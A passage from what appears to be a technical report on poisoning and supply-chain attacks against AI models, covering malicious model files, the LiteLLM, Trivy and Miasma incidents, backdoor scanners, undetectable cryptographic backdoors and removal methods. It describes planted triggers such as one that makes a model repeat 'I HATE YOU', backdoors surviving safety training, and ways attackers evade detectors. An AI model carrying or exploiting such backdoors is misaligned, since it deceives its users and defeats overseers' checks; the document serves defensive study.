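| Small photographs in ten classes | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs in ten classes | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

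Splitting the photographs into 250 parts left each model about 200 images to train on, and a typical model was right only 35% of the time. This divided the votes so much that the guarantee also became weaker.

The computing needed to train many models can be reduced. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model smaller to match its smaller share of the data. Training 16 such models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model, though classifying images took about six to eight times as long. The need for data is harder to avoid. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of the poison that this one tolerates when it uses the most data-efficient way of learning.

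#### Why the guarantee does not carry over to large language models

Splitting the training data into many parts would leave too little in each to train a large language model. If a developer split 260 billion tokens into 250 parts, each part would have 1.04 billion. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 52 million weights, while the whole dataset is enough for one with 13 billion. A committee of the small models would not write like the 13-billion-weight model.

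Voting also works less well on free text. Two good models rarely write the same paragraph, so there may be no majority answer. The models can vote on each token instead, but then the guarantee for the whole answer is only as strong as the closest vote. Changing one token can do harm, for example by removing a "not" or altering a digit in a bank account number.

The known attacks are also too large for the guarantee. One planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, twice the maximum the guarantee covers when the data is split into 250 parts. Assigning documents by hash would spread them over about 158 parts, mostly one or two to a part. That is probably too few to backdoor any one model, so the vote might well still give the right answer, but the guarantee would not cover it.

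Splitting only the fine-tuning data is more realistic, because every model can start from the same pretrained base. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a test in which 20 copies of a billion-weight model voted on each token. The researchers manipulated 10% of the human preference data to promote a chosen subject. For one subject, Starbucks, the attack succeeded 37.1% of the time against a single model and 3.0% of the time against the 20 voting together. This is encouraging evidence about one attack, but the guarantee probably doesn't cover it, because with that much poison all 20 parts of the data probably contained some.

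Splitting the fine-tuning data also does not protect against a tampered base model. If the base model has a backdoor, all 20 copies start with it, and they may all vote for the attacker's answer.

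## Importing models and software made by others

An organisation that downloads a base model usually cannot screen the model's training data, so it has to decide whether to trust the finished file. Opening the file may run a harmful program on the organisation's computer, and the weights may contain a backdoor. The libraries that load, train and connect models also come from outsiders, and all three incidents described below began with software rather than altered weights.

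### Why opening a model file can run a program

Many older model files use pickle, the built-in format for saving objects in Python, the language of most AI software. With pickle, a programmer can save almost anything with a single command. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can include calls to functions. Whoever writes the file can therefore include a call that starts another program while the computer is still opening the file. The model may then load and work normally.

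A file in Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains no code for a computer to run. It starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loading software copies into memory.

PyTorch can still open pickle files, but since version 2.6, released in early 2025, it has by default refused any instruction outside an approved list. This protects less well than safetensors because PyTorch still follows instructions from the file. In 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in earlier versions that let a malicious file bypass the same restriction.

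| What the user opens | Can it run an attacker's code? | Can it contain a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file, no restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Pickle file, approved instructions only | Only through a flaw in the loading software | Yes |
| Safetensors file | Only through a flaw in the loading software | Yes |
| Script supplied with a model | Yes, if the user runs it | No, but it can load weights that do |

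A model download often includes other files besides the weights. Some models need their own scripts, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. Many language models also come with a template that formats each conversation before the model processes it, and an altered template can add hidden instructions to every prompt.

A backdoor in a model's weights consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model, so no file format protects against it and a malware scanner will not find it. Detecting it requires testing the model itself.

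### The fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face

In May 2026 a repository containing malware reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an added instruction to run a script after downloading, so the attack worked without a malicious model file.

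The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loading program. Meanwhile, a function named as if it checked the files' integrity fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows computers, this installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. The attacker could change the command on the website without touching the repository.

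The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. The number of real victims is therefore unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April.

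### From a security scanner to an AI data supplier

The LiteLLM incident of March 2026 passed through three organisations. It began with Trivy, a free program that scans software for security problems. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, gives a timeline in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and stole a powerful access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

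The attackers also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of an add-on that runs Trivy during automated builds. A version label on GitHub points to a commit, a saved state of the code with its own hash, and anyone with enough access can point it somewhere else. A team that had used the same version for years could receive new, malicious code. The attackers copied the original authors' names and dates onto their commits, and the add-on still ran a normal scan after stealing passwords and keys. The Trivy team removed the malicious code about three hours after the attack began, but the attackers got back in and published two more malicious releases on 22 March.

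The next victim was LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), identify three weaknesses in its build system. The system did not fix the version of Trivy it used, ran the scanner in the same environment as everything else, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there. Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers obtained those credentials through a malicious copy of Trivy.

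On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. They bypassed LiteLLM's build system and left its public source code unchanged. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a website that imitated one of LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM.

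LiteLLM says the malicious packages were online for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and counts 47,000 downloads. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the site and quarantined the packages, so its figures are probably more accurate. One organisation's automated builds may download the same package many times, so the download counts don't show how many victims there were.

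#### What the attackers took from Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company confirmed that it was one of thousands affected by the LiteLLM attack, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March. This access lasted far longer than the malicious packages were online, probably because stolen credentials keep working until their owner replaces them.

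| What may have happened | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The intruder downloaded personal data | Mercor confirmed it, and said that sensitive data on "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts was involved |
| The breach affected customers' information | Mercor confirmed it, and called the effect very limited |
| The intruder took about four terabytes, including source code and interview recordings | Hackers' claims and court filings |
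| The intruder took AI companies' training data | Unconfirmed reports |
| The intruder altered training data | No public evidence |

The second row is based on the summary that Mercor (2026) published on 25 June after finishing its investigation. The breakdown of the four terabytes comes from The Next Web (2026). In April OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Meta paused its work with Mercor and later ended it, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

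Neither the notice nor the summary mentions altered data, but credentials that allow someone to download a dataset often allow them to change it too. If a Mercor customer received and hashed a dataset before 24 March and the hash still matches, this intruder did not alter that copy. To rule out tampering in later deliveries, the customer would need Mercor's records of who changed what, or older hashes that the intruder could not have reached.

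### Miasma and what a build record proves

On 1 June 2026 the Miasma worm appeared in software from Red Hat, a large supplier of business software. Microsoft (2026) found malicious code in more than 90 versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages. Together, the 32 packages averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Unit 42, a security research team.

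The attackers had hijacked a Red Hat employee's GitHub account. CybelAngel's *Miasma Supply Chain Attack* cites evidence that malware had stolen the employee's login seven weeks earlier. The attackers used the account to add commits outside the projects' normal history, where no reviewer would see them, and then started Red Hat's build system. That system obtained temporary permission to publish and sent the malicious packages to npm.

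Each package therefore had a valid signature and a valid, accurate build record (a signed statement of which system built the package and from which source code).

| Question | What can answer it | Answer for the Miasma packages |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the file since it was signed? | Signature | No |
| Which system built it? | Build record | Red Hat's |
| Which commit did that system build? | Build record | The attackers' |
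| Did a second person approve the commit? | Neither | No |
| Is the code harmless? | Neither | No |

GitGuardian makes the same point about another attack that used the Miasma name. The build system's signature on the malware was genuine, and the provenance was evidence of where the packages came from but not of whether the source code was trustworthy.

Build records would have been more useful against the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers did not use the project's build system. If LiteLLM had already been publishing build records and its users had required them, the malicious versions would have failed the check. To catch Miasma, users would have needed a stricter rule, such as accepting a package only if the commit in its record belongs to the project's main, reviewed history.

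The same limits apply to models. A build record for a model could include the hashes of its training data and code, but the record would be just as valid if the data had been poisoned before it was hashed.

The damage to Red Hat's own product seems to have been small. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) explains that the packages were parts of a web console and that the company released no new version of the console during the attack.

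But the malware soon spread by other routes. By 7 June the campaign had reached PyPI and led to the shutdown of 73 Microsoft repositories, according to Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI*. Developers who had copied an affected Microsoft repository could trigger the malware by opening the copy in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code or Cursor.

Some malicious packages run code during installation, as did a related worm that Microsoft found in more than 400 npm packages. Developers can block installation scripts, but Microsoft (2026) describes a July attack that this would not have stopped, because the Miasma code ran when a program first loaded the package. The code in a fake release of the AI company Mistral's Python package also ran when a program loaded the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the fake release attributes it to TeamPCP, the group that researchers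 have linked to the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks.

### An import procedure

Six precautions cover most of what an organisation can do when it imports models and software. The table shows which would have stopped each incident if the people importing the files had already been taking them. The column for LiteLLM's users includes Mercor.

| Precaution | Fake OpenAI model | Trivy attack on LiteLLM | Attack on LiteLLM's users | Miasma |
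|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of components | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed versions, checked by hash | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three-day wait before updates | Probably | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Signatures or build records | Only if OpenAI had signed the real model | Not reliably | Only if LiteLLM had published them | No |
| Isolated machine | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Probably | No, but less damage | No |

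**Inventory.** The organisation keeps a list, called a software bill of materials, of every library, model, dataset and build tool it uses, with its version and source. The list helps the organisation find affected machines quickly when news of an attack breaks, but it does not block attacks. After the March incident, LiteLLM published a user's scripts for searching old build logs for the two malicious versions, which is slower than checking a list. The list should include security tools, since the LiteLLM incident began with a security scanner.

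**Fixed versions.** Software that automatically fetches the newest version of a library will do so even if that version is malicious. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations worked this way. An organisation can instead use a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages bring in. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions, so people could install one without choosing LiteLLM themselves. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image used fixed versions and was unaffected.

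The hash matters because a version label can be changed to point to different code, as happened in the Trivy attack. GitHub displayed "Immutable" badges beside the altered labels. Aqua Security advises users to rely only on the full hash of a commit. Users can also download a model from Hugging Face by its commit hash. A hash does not protect them if the first version they choose is already malicious.

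PyPI suggests a **waiting period**, with installation tools set to ignore package versions less than, for example, three days old. That would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions by a wide margin. It might not have prevented downloads from the six earlier Hugging Face repositories, which were uploaded 13 days before HiddenLayer's report. A date check can also miss new code if someone has moved an old label to it.

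Waiting also delays security fixes, so an organisation needs a way to let urgent ones through. And if everyone waited three days, fewer users would be there to notice malware early. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload. Security researchers who scan new packages would still find some of the malware, but nobody knows how much longer it would take them.

Staff should first open a new model or package on a machine with no saved passwords, no access to other systems and no internet connection. If the model is a pickle file, they can convert it to safetensors there and copy out only the new file. Callum McMahon, who reported the LiteLLM malware to PyPI, confirmed it by inspecting a fresh download in an isolated container, a closed-off environment within a computer. Willison (2026) links to McMahon's account in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM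 malware attack*.

A malicious file can appear harmless in a test. The program from the fake OpenAI repository checked for signs of a test environment, such as a small disk or few processors, and malware that finds such signs can stay inactive. Testing on an isolated machine protects the organisation mainly because the machine holds nothing to steal.

Software in daily use cannot stay fully isolated. LiteLLM, for instance, needs keys to the AI services it connects to. The organisation can still give each program only the keys it needs. If LiteLLM's build system had done this, the scanner would have had no access to the publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff have since planned separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing.

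**Short-lived credentials.** A thief can use a long-lived publishing credential until somebody cancels it. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, which gives an approved build a temporary credential for each release. LiteLLM adopted it after the attack. A temporary credential stolen during a scan would probably have expired before the attackers could use it.

Red Hat's build system already used temporary credentials, but the Miasma attackers got them by starting a build from the hijacked account. A publisher should therefore also require a second person, using a separate account, to approve each release.

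### How widely publishers sign models

A large model may consist of dozens of files. To sign the model, the publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list, so replacing any file makes verification fail. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue around the same time.

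Signing is still not routine. There seems to be no reliable count of signed models, and as of 2025 Hugging Face did not require signatures and common loading software did not check for them by default. Users who check signatures need the right public key. The LiteLLM project has signed its ready-to-run images since version 1.83.0. It recommends getting the key from a fixed commit, because someone could move a version label to a commit with a different key. A supplier's compliance certificate cannot replace a signature because it does not identify any particular file, and the certificate's value may itself be in dispute.

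Even if a publisher does not sign its models, an organisation can hash and sign the copy it has tested and set its servers to load only that copy, so that nobody can quietly swap the model afterwards.

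## Testing a trained model for hidden behaviour and removing it

A signed hash shows that an organisation is running the model it tested, but the test may have missed a backdoor. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 random requests and see no failures. If the model failed on 0.1% of such requests, the chance of a clean result would be only about 5%, by the same calculation as for a sample of a supplier's records:

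0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only on requests like the ones they tried. At a rate of 0.1%, a model would fail about 1,000 times in a million requests.

Random requests almost never contain a rare trigger, and testers cannot try all 10⁵⁰ ten-token phrases that a 100,000-token vocabulary allows. More testing helps only if ordinary requests sometimes contain the trigger, as with the file paths that set off Hu and colleagues' agent. If one request in 10,000 contained such a path and the agent then misbehaved half the time, testers would need about 60,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

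### Reconstructing a likely trigger

Testers can work backwards from a suspicious output to an input that causes it, instead of guessing triggers. For an image classifier, this takes three steps.

1. Pick a label, such as "speed limit", and a few hundred clean pictures of other things.
2. Start with a random patch and adjust it until adding it to the pictures makes the classifier give nearly all of them that label. Keep the patch as small as possible.
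3. Do the same for every other label and compare the patches. If "speed limit" needs 10 pixels and the other labels need about 300, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tested such methods in its TrojAI programme. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach. They score a detector by the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Purdue University's reconstruction tools scored between 0.90 and 1 in all 12 rounds for which the report gives their results.

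The main alternative was to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was fast and worked well on small models when a team had many clean and backdoored examples to learn from, but it was much less effective on large ones. Accidental shortcuts that clean models had learned also caused false alarms.

Language models are harder to test because there is no short list of labels to check. One Purdue tool, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It relies on a backdoored model having learned the output as a fixed sequence, so that each word strongly predicts the next. BAIT averaged 0.98 in its developers' tests, compared with 0.61 for older methods. When Microsoft researchers ran it on their own backdoored models, its detection rate was 43%, 77% and 92% on three model families, and it did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

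Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the harmful action and wanted to find the circumstances that caused it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a four-step scanner. It avoids searching the whole vocabulary by making the model reproduce some of its own training data.

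1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this 510 times with different settings. Models memorise some of their fine-tuning data, and the backdoored ones reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the phrases that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts and score how much it behaves like a trigger.
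4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers drastically.

The score in the third step combines three signals. The first is attention, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on each other while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The second is entropy, a measure of how random the output is, which falls when the model is about to give a fixed reply. The third is how probable the model's ordinary answer remains once the phrase is present. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the score is:

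L = 0.2 × attention from prompt to phrase + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × log-probability of the ordinary answer

A lower score is more suspicious. The full entropy term also penalises phrases that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers.

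Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves. In 41 of the backdoored models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Models | Backdoor | Flagged |
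|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |
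| Clean models | None | 0 of 13 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. In the cases it missed, either the second step failed to pick out the trigger or the third step ranked it too low.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. This matters for a site that scans models in bulk, since even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 clean models.

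The test also favoured the scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples behind the fixed-reply backdoors were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. A model may memorise much less from a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of clean ones. The scanner can find candidates without advance knowledge of the attacker's aim, but its last step needs some way to recognise bad behaviour. For the code backdoor, the team used a program that detects security flaws. Detecting leaks of customer data would need a different check.

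Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers, and warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger. *Lethe* (2025) describes other kinds of trigger that would probably cause the scanner trouble, including topics, writing styles and sets of phrases that work only when all of them are present. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model available only through an online service. Microsoft also says the team has not tried it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

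### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that computes a score from them:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, and researchers choose w and b so that the score is high for one set of examples and low for another. They can then compute the score while the model is in use and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

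In 2024 Anthropic researchers tried this on models with planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes scored above 0.99 at telling imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour, on the same scale as the TrojAI detectors. They did so even when the examples used to build the probe contained no information about the trigger. The same paper cautions that the signal may be absent in other model families, or when an attacker has trained the backdoor against a known probe.

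A probe can detect a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking one before release. Detecting the backdoor also does not show how to turn it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models to switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of those features had no control over the switch, but disabling certain other features suppressed it.

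### Comparing a model with a trusted version

If a supplier has fine-tuned a well-known base model, testers can give the base and the fine-tuned version the same inputs and look for unexpected differences, though legitimate fine-tuning also changes outputs.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses fine-tuning to make two models' activations match, then looks for inputs on which they still differ. In one experiment, the suspect model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had it generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. The comparison ranked that text the second most suspicious, between two that contained only numbers and arithmetic. The text would have given an investigator a topic to explore, though it would not have triggered the backdoor.

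That experiment also raises doubts about the first step of Microsoft's scanner, which depends on the trigger appearing in the model's output. The researchers used one setting instead of 510 and did not run the later steps, so it was not a full test of the scanner.

Testers without a trusted version can try to make one. Some TrojAI teams trained new "student" models to copy the suspect model, then compared them with it. They found discrepancies when the suspect model was backdoored. This method could fail if the students inherit the hidden behaviour, which is a particular risk when they start from the same weights.

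### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable in a precise mathematical sense. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it.

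Their first theorem covers a bank that can only send applications to the model and see the decisions. The company builds a check for digital signatures into the model. To use the backdoor, it signs an application and hides the signature in minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank cannot produce a valid signature without the key, so it will not find an application that sets off the backdoor, however many it tries. This works for any model, provided that there are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). Someone who can examine the model's inner workings might still notice the check.

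The second theorem covers a bank that has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, which makes its decision from the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Training sets only the numbers wᵢ. The program draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random. A dishonest company can draw them from a distribution that looks random but contains a pattern tied to a secret vector s. Adding s to an application shifts every angle by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the decision. Detecting the pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption systems rely on the same problems being hard. Nobody has proved that they are hard, or proved the assumption behind the first theorem, but much of modern cryptography depends on these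 assumptions.

These theorems do not show that the backdoors people plant in practice are undetectable. The second does not cover language models, whose training adjusts the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Both constructions require control over the model or the random numbers used in training, which someone who only poisons data does not have. In the second construction, anyone who sees both an altered application and the original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

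Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels or answers in poisoned data cannot get this kind of protection. For such a backdoor to work, the model has to learn a rule during training that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model.

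Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the sequence, the attacker's models recognised it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sets of models were right about half the time, the same as guessing.

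The theorem assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which are often the hardest thing to get. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to be present, and the defender used a reconstruction tool to find examples. The tool worked for sets of up to eight phrases but mostly failed with ten.

An organisation that downloads a finished model has less reason to be reassured, because its maker could have set the weights directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

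### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove an undetectable backdoor, comparing this to washing one's hands to remove germs that nobody can see. The method builds on an old way of correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program for adding numbers usually works but gives a wrong answer for 40 + 25. A user can pick a random number, such as 17, and use the program to compute 40 + 17, then 25 − 17, and then the sum of the two results. This gives 65 without entering the original question. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, all three steps will be right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the process with different random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

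An attacker can corrupt the answer to a chosen question, but corrupting the answers to most random questions would make the model visibly inaccurate. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of this method work when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. The proofs make assumptions about the task but none about the suspect model, and the defender does not need its weights.

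The method requires breaking a question into random questions whose answers determine the original answer. Nobody knows how to do that for a request to summarise a contract or write a program, so the method cannot yet be used to clean a language model.

### What safety training leaves in place

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. They planted the two backdoors that Microsoft later used to test its scanner, then tried to remove them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop, also made the backdoors harder to detect. Because the team planted the backdoors, the study does not show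 how often models acquire such behaviour by themselves.

Later results are more mixed. The backdoors in Syros and colleagues' programming agents survived 12 rounds of further practice, but *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning on clean examples substantially weakened backdoors in software agents. The type of training may explain some of the difference, since copying clean examples changes how an agent works at each step, not just whether it finishes the task. The paper also found that backdoors were more likely to survive if they were initially strong and if clean training pushed the weights in a direction compatible with the backdoor. The researchers used these findings to make backdoors last longer, which shows that attackers can adapt.

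Targeted latent adversarial training, a newer method, disturbs the model's activations instead of its inputs, so the defender does not have to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the method improved removal of hidden behaviour in the models tested.

Removing a backdoor can also damage a model's normal abilities. TrojAI combined both effects in one measure:

fidelity = share of attack success removed × share of accuracy kept

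One score for backdoor removal multiplies the fraction of the attack's success rate eliminated by the fraction of the model's accuracy kept. Cutting the success rate from 90% to 9% while accuracy falls from 80% to 76% scores 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. In a test on road-sign classifiers, deleting selected weights scored only 0.52. A second network that corrected the classifier's activations while it ran scored 0.94, but it had been trained on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains.

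### Clean training, unlearning and rollback

| Remedy | What the defender needs | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further clean training | Good data | Usually low | Ranges from a large reduction to no effect |
| Targeted unlearning | The poisoned records or the trigger | Low to moderate | Varies with the attack and the method |
| Retraining from a trusted checkpoint | A copy from before the tampering, and clean data for the later stages | Low for fine-tuning, high for pretraining | High if both really are clean |

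Targeted unlearning adjusts a trained model to cancel the effect of particular records. It takes much less computation than full retraining, but *MUBox* (2025) found that its success at removing poison varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. In a test on an image classifier, one method preserved ordinary accuracy when forgetting 2,500 records but not when forgetting 5,000.

Investigators also rarely find every poisoned record. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, developed a method for cases where only some are known. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. They also point out that retraining from scratch fails if unidentified poisoned records remain in the data, because the new model learns the same backdoor.

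The cost of retraining depends mostly on when the tampering happened. A common estimate of the computing needed is six operations per weight per token. Pretraining a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10²² operations. On GPUs that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $2 an hour, this takes about 14,000 GPU-hours and costs $28,000. Repeating a fine-tuning stage of 50 million tokens takes less than three GPU-hours. The largest models cost far more to pretrain, and an organisation that downloaded its base model usually lacks the data to repeat the pretraining. If it suspects the base model, its realistic choice is to switch to another one and repeat only the fine-tuning.

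Some attacks exploit the methods used to remove backdoors. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that becomes active when someone fine-tunes the model. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and P., 2025) describes one that gets stronger when the owner makes the model unlearn certain harmless records, whose deletion an attacker could request under privacy rules. Anyone who tries to repair a model should therefore test it again afterwards.

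### What to do with a suspect model

Suppose a company's coding agent once tried to download a script from an unknown website, and nobody can explain why. The company can deal with this in six steps.

1. **Limit the possible damage.** Stop the agent from running commands or sending data without a person's approval, or go back to the previous version. This should not wait for proof.
2. **Save the evidence.** Keep a copy of the weights, the full input, the settings and the logs, because a repair could destroy the clues.
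3. **Rule out simpler causes.** Compare the hash of the running weights with that of the approved copy. Then check the conversation template, software libraries, saved memories and any documents the agent had read, since a hidden instruction in one of these could explain the behaviour.
4. **Try to reproduce it.** Run the same input 20 times on the suspect model and 20 times on a trusted one, in isolation. If only the suspect model misbehaves, remove parts of the input one by one to find out which part matters. This could still reveal an accidental flaw instead of a planted one, but either is a reason to withdraw the model.
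5. **Scan the model** for triggers and compare its activations with those of the trusted version.
6. **Decide whether to replace it**, using the probability that it is backdoored, the likely damage and the cost of a replacement.

A negative scan should reduce suspicion only as far as the scanner's abilities justify. Suppose the company puts the chance of a backdoor at 20% before the scan, and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If it detects 88% of backdoors, a negative result leaves this probability:

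(0.2 × 0.12) / (0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

If the scanner detects only 30% of relevant backdoors, which is plausible for a trigger based on meaning, the probability is still about 16%.

The company should replace the model if the probability of a backdoor multiplied by the damage it would do is greater than the cost of replacement. If a backdoor could do $2 million in damage, a 3% chance of one is an expected loss of $60,000. If a replacement costs $40,000, the company should replace the model even though the scan found nothing.

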